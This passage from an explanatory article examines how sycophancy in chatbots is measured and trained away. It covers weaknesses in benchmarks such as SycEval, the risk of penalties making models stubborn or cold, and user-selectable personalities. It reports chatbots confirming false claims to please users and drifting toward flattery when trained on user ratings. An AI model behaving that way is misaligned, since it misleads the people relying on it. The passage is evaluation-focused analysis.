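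Many sycophancy scores wouldn't reveal the damage. The main measure from Meta's grader, for example, doesn't count needless challenges to valid claims, so a chatbot that disputed everything would get a perfect score. Tests in which users object to an answer have a similar weakness if they count every changed answer as a failure. SycEval, one of the benchmarks that Yang and colleagues used, separates "regressive" changes, which replace a right answer with a wrong one, from "progressive" changes, which correct a mistake. A developer that penalised both would teach its chatbot to be stubborn. A better test would use pairs of similar messages, one true and one false, and require the chatbot to respond correctly to both.

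Penalising agreement can also make a chatbot cold. The positivity gap doesn't penalise warmth, because a chatbot that is equally warm about poems the user likes and dislikes has a gap of zero, but a chatbot that praises every bad poem would also pass. Rubrics that reward the opposite of a kind value are cruder. In Meta's experiment, they reduced inappropriate agreement by only about one percentage point compared with a neutral judge, and Meta didn't report how pleasant the resulting models were to talk to.

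Some of the users who protested when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o wanted emotional support or a creative partner, and a chatbot can provide either without endorsing anything false. A developer that penalised every compliment would take something valuable from these users for little benefit.

### Letting users choose a personality

Letting users choose a chatbot's personality avoids the need to find one manner that suits everybody. Someone who picks ChatGPT's "friendly" option gets more warmth without making it the default for a person who wants blunt advice on a contract. The choice is also more deliberate than a thumbs-up, since the user makes it once for many conversations and can reverse it.

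But choosing a chatbot's personality doesn't settle how often it should confirm false claims. Someone who picks "friendly" has asked for a kind tone, and probably still wants accurate information about the interest on their credit card. Research on whether a warmer tone makes a model less accurate has given conflicting results, so a developer can't assume that the friendly version is as reliable as the candid one. The GPT-5 system card doesn't give sycophancy scores for each personality. The most useful figures would come from testing every personality on the same true and false claims, with the same limit on how often it may confirm the false ones.

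Selectable personalities also do little for people who never open the settings, and a habit trained into one option can spread to the rest, as the "Nerdy" personality's talk of goblins did. Training each option on its own users' ratings could also make the friendly version steadily more sycophantic while the product's average sycophancy barely changed, because people who choose a warm chatbot for reassurance may reward agreement more than others do. A developer can avoid this by teaching each personality its tone from written examples and applying the same penalty for false agreement to all of them.
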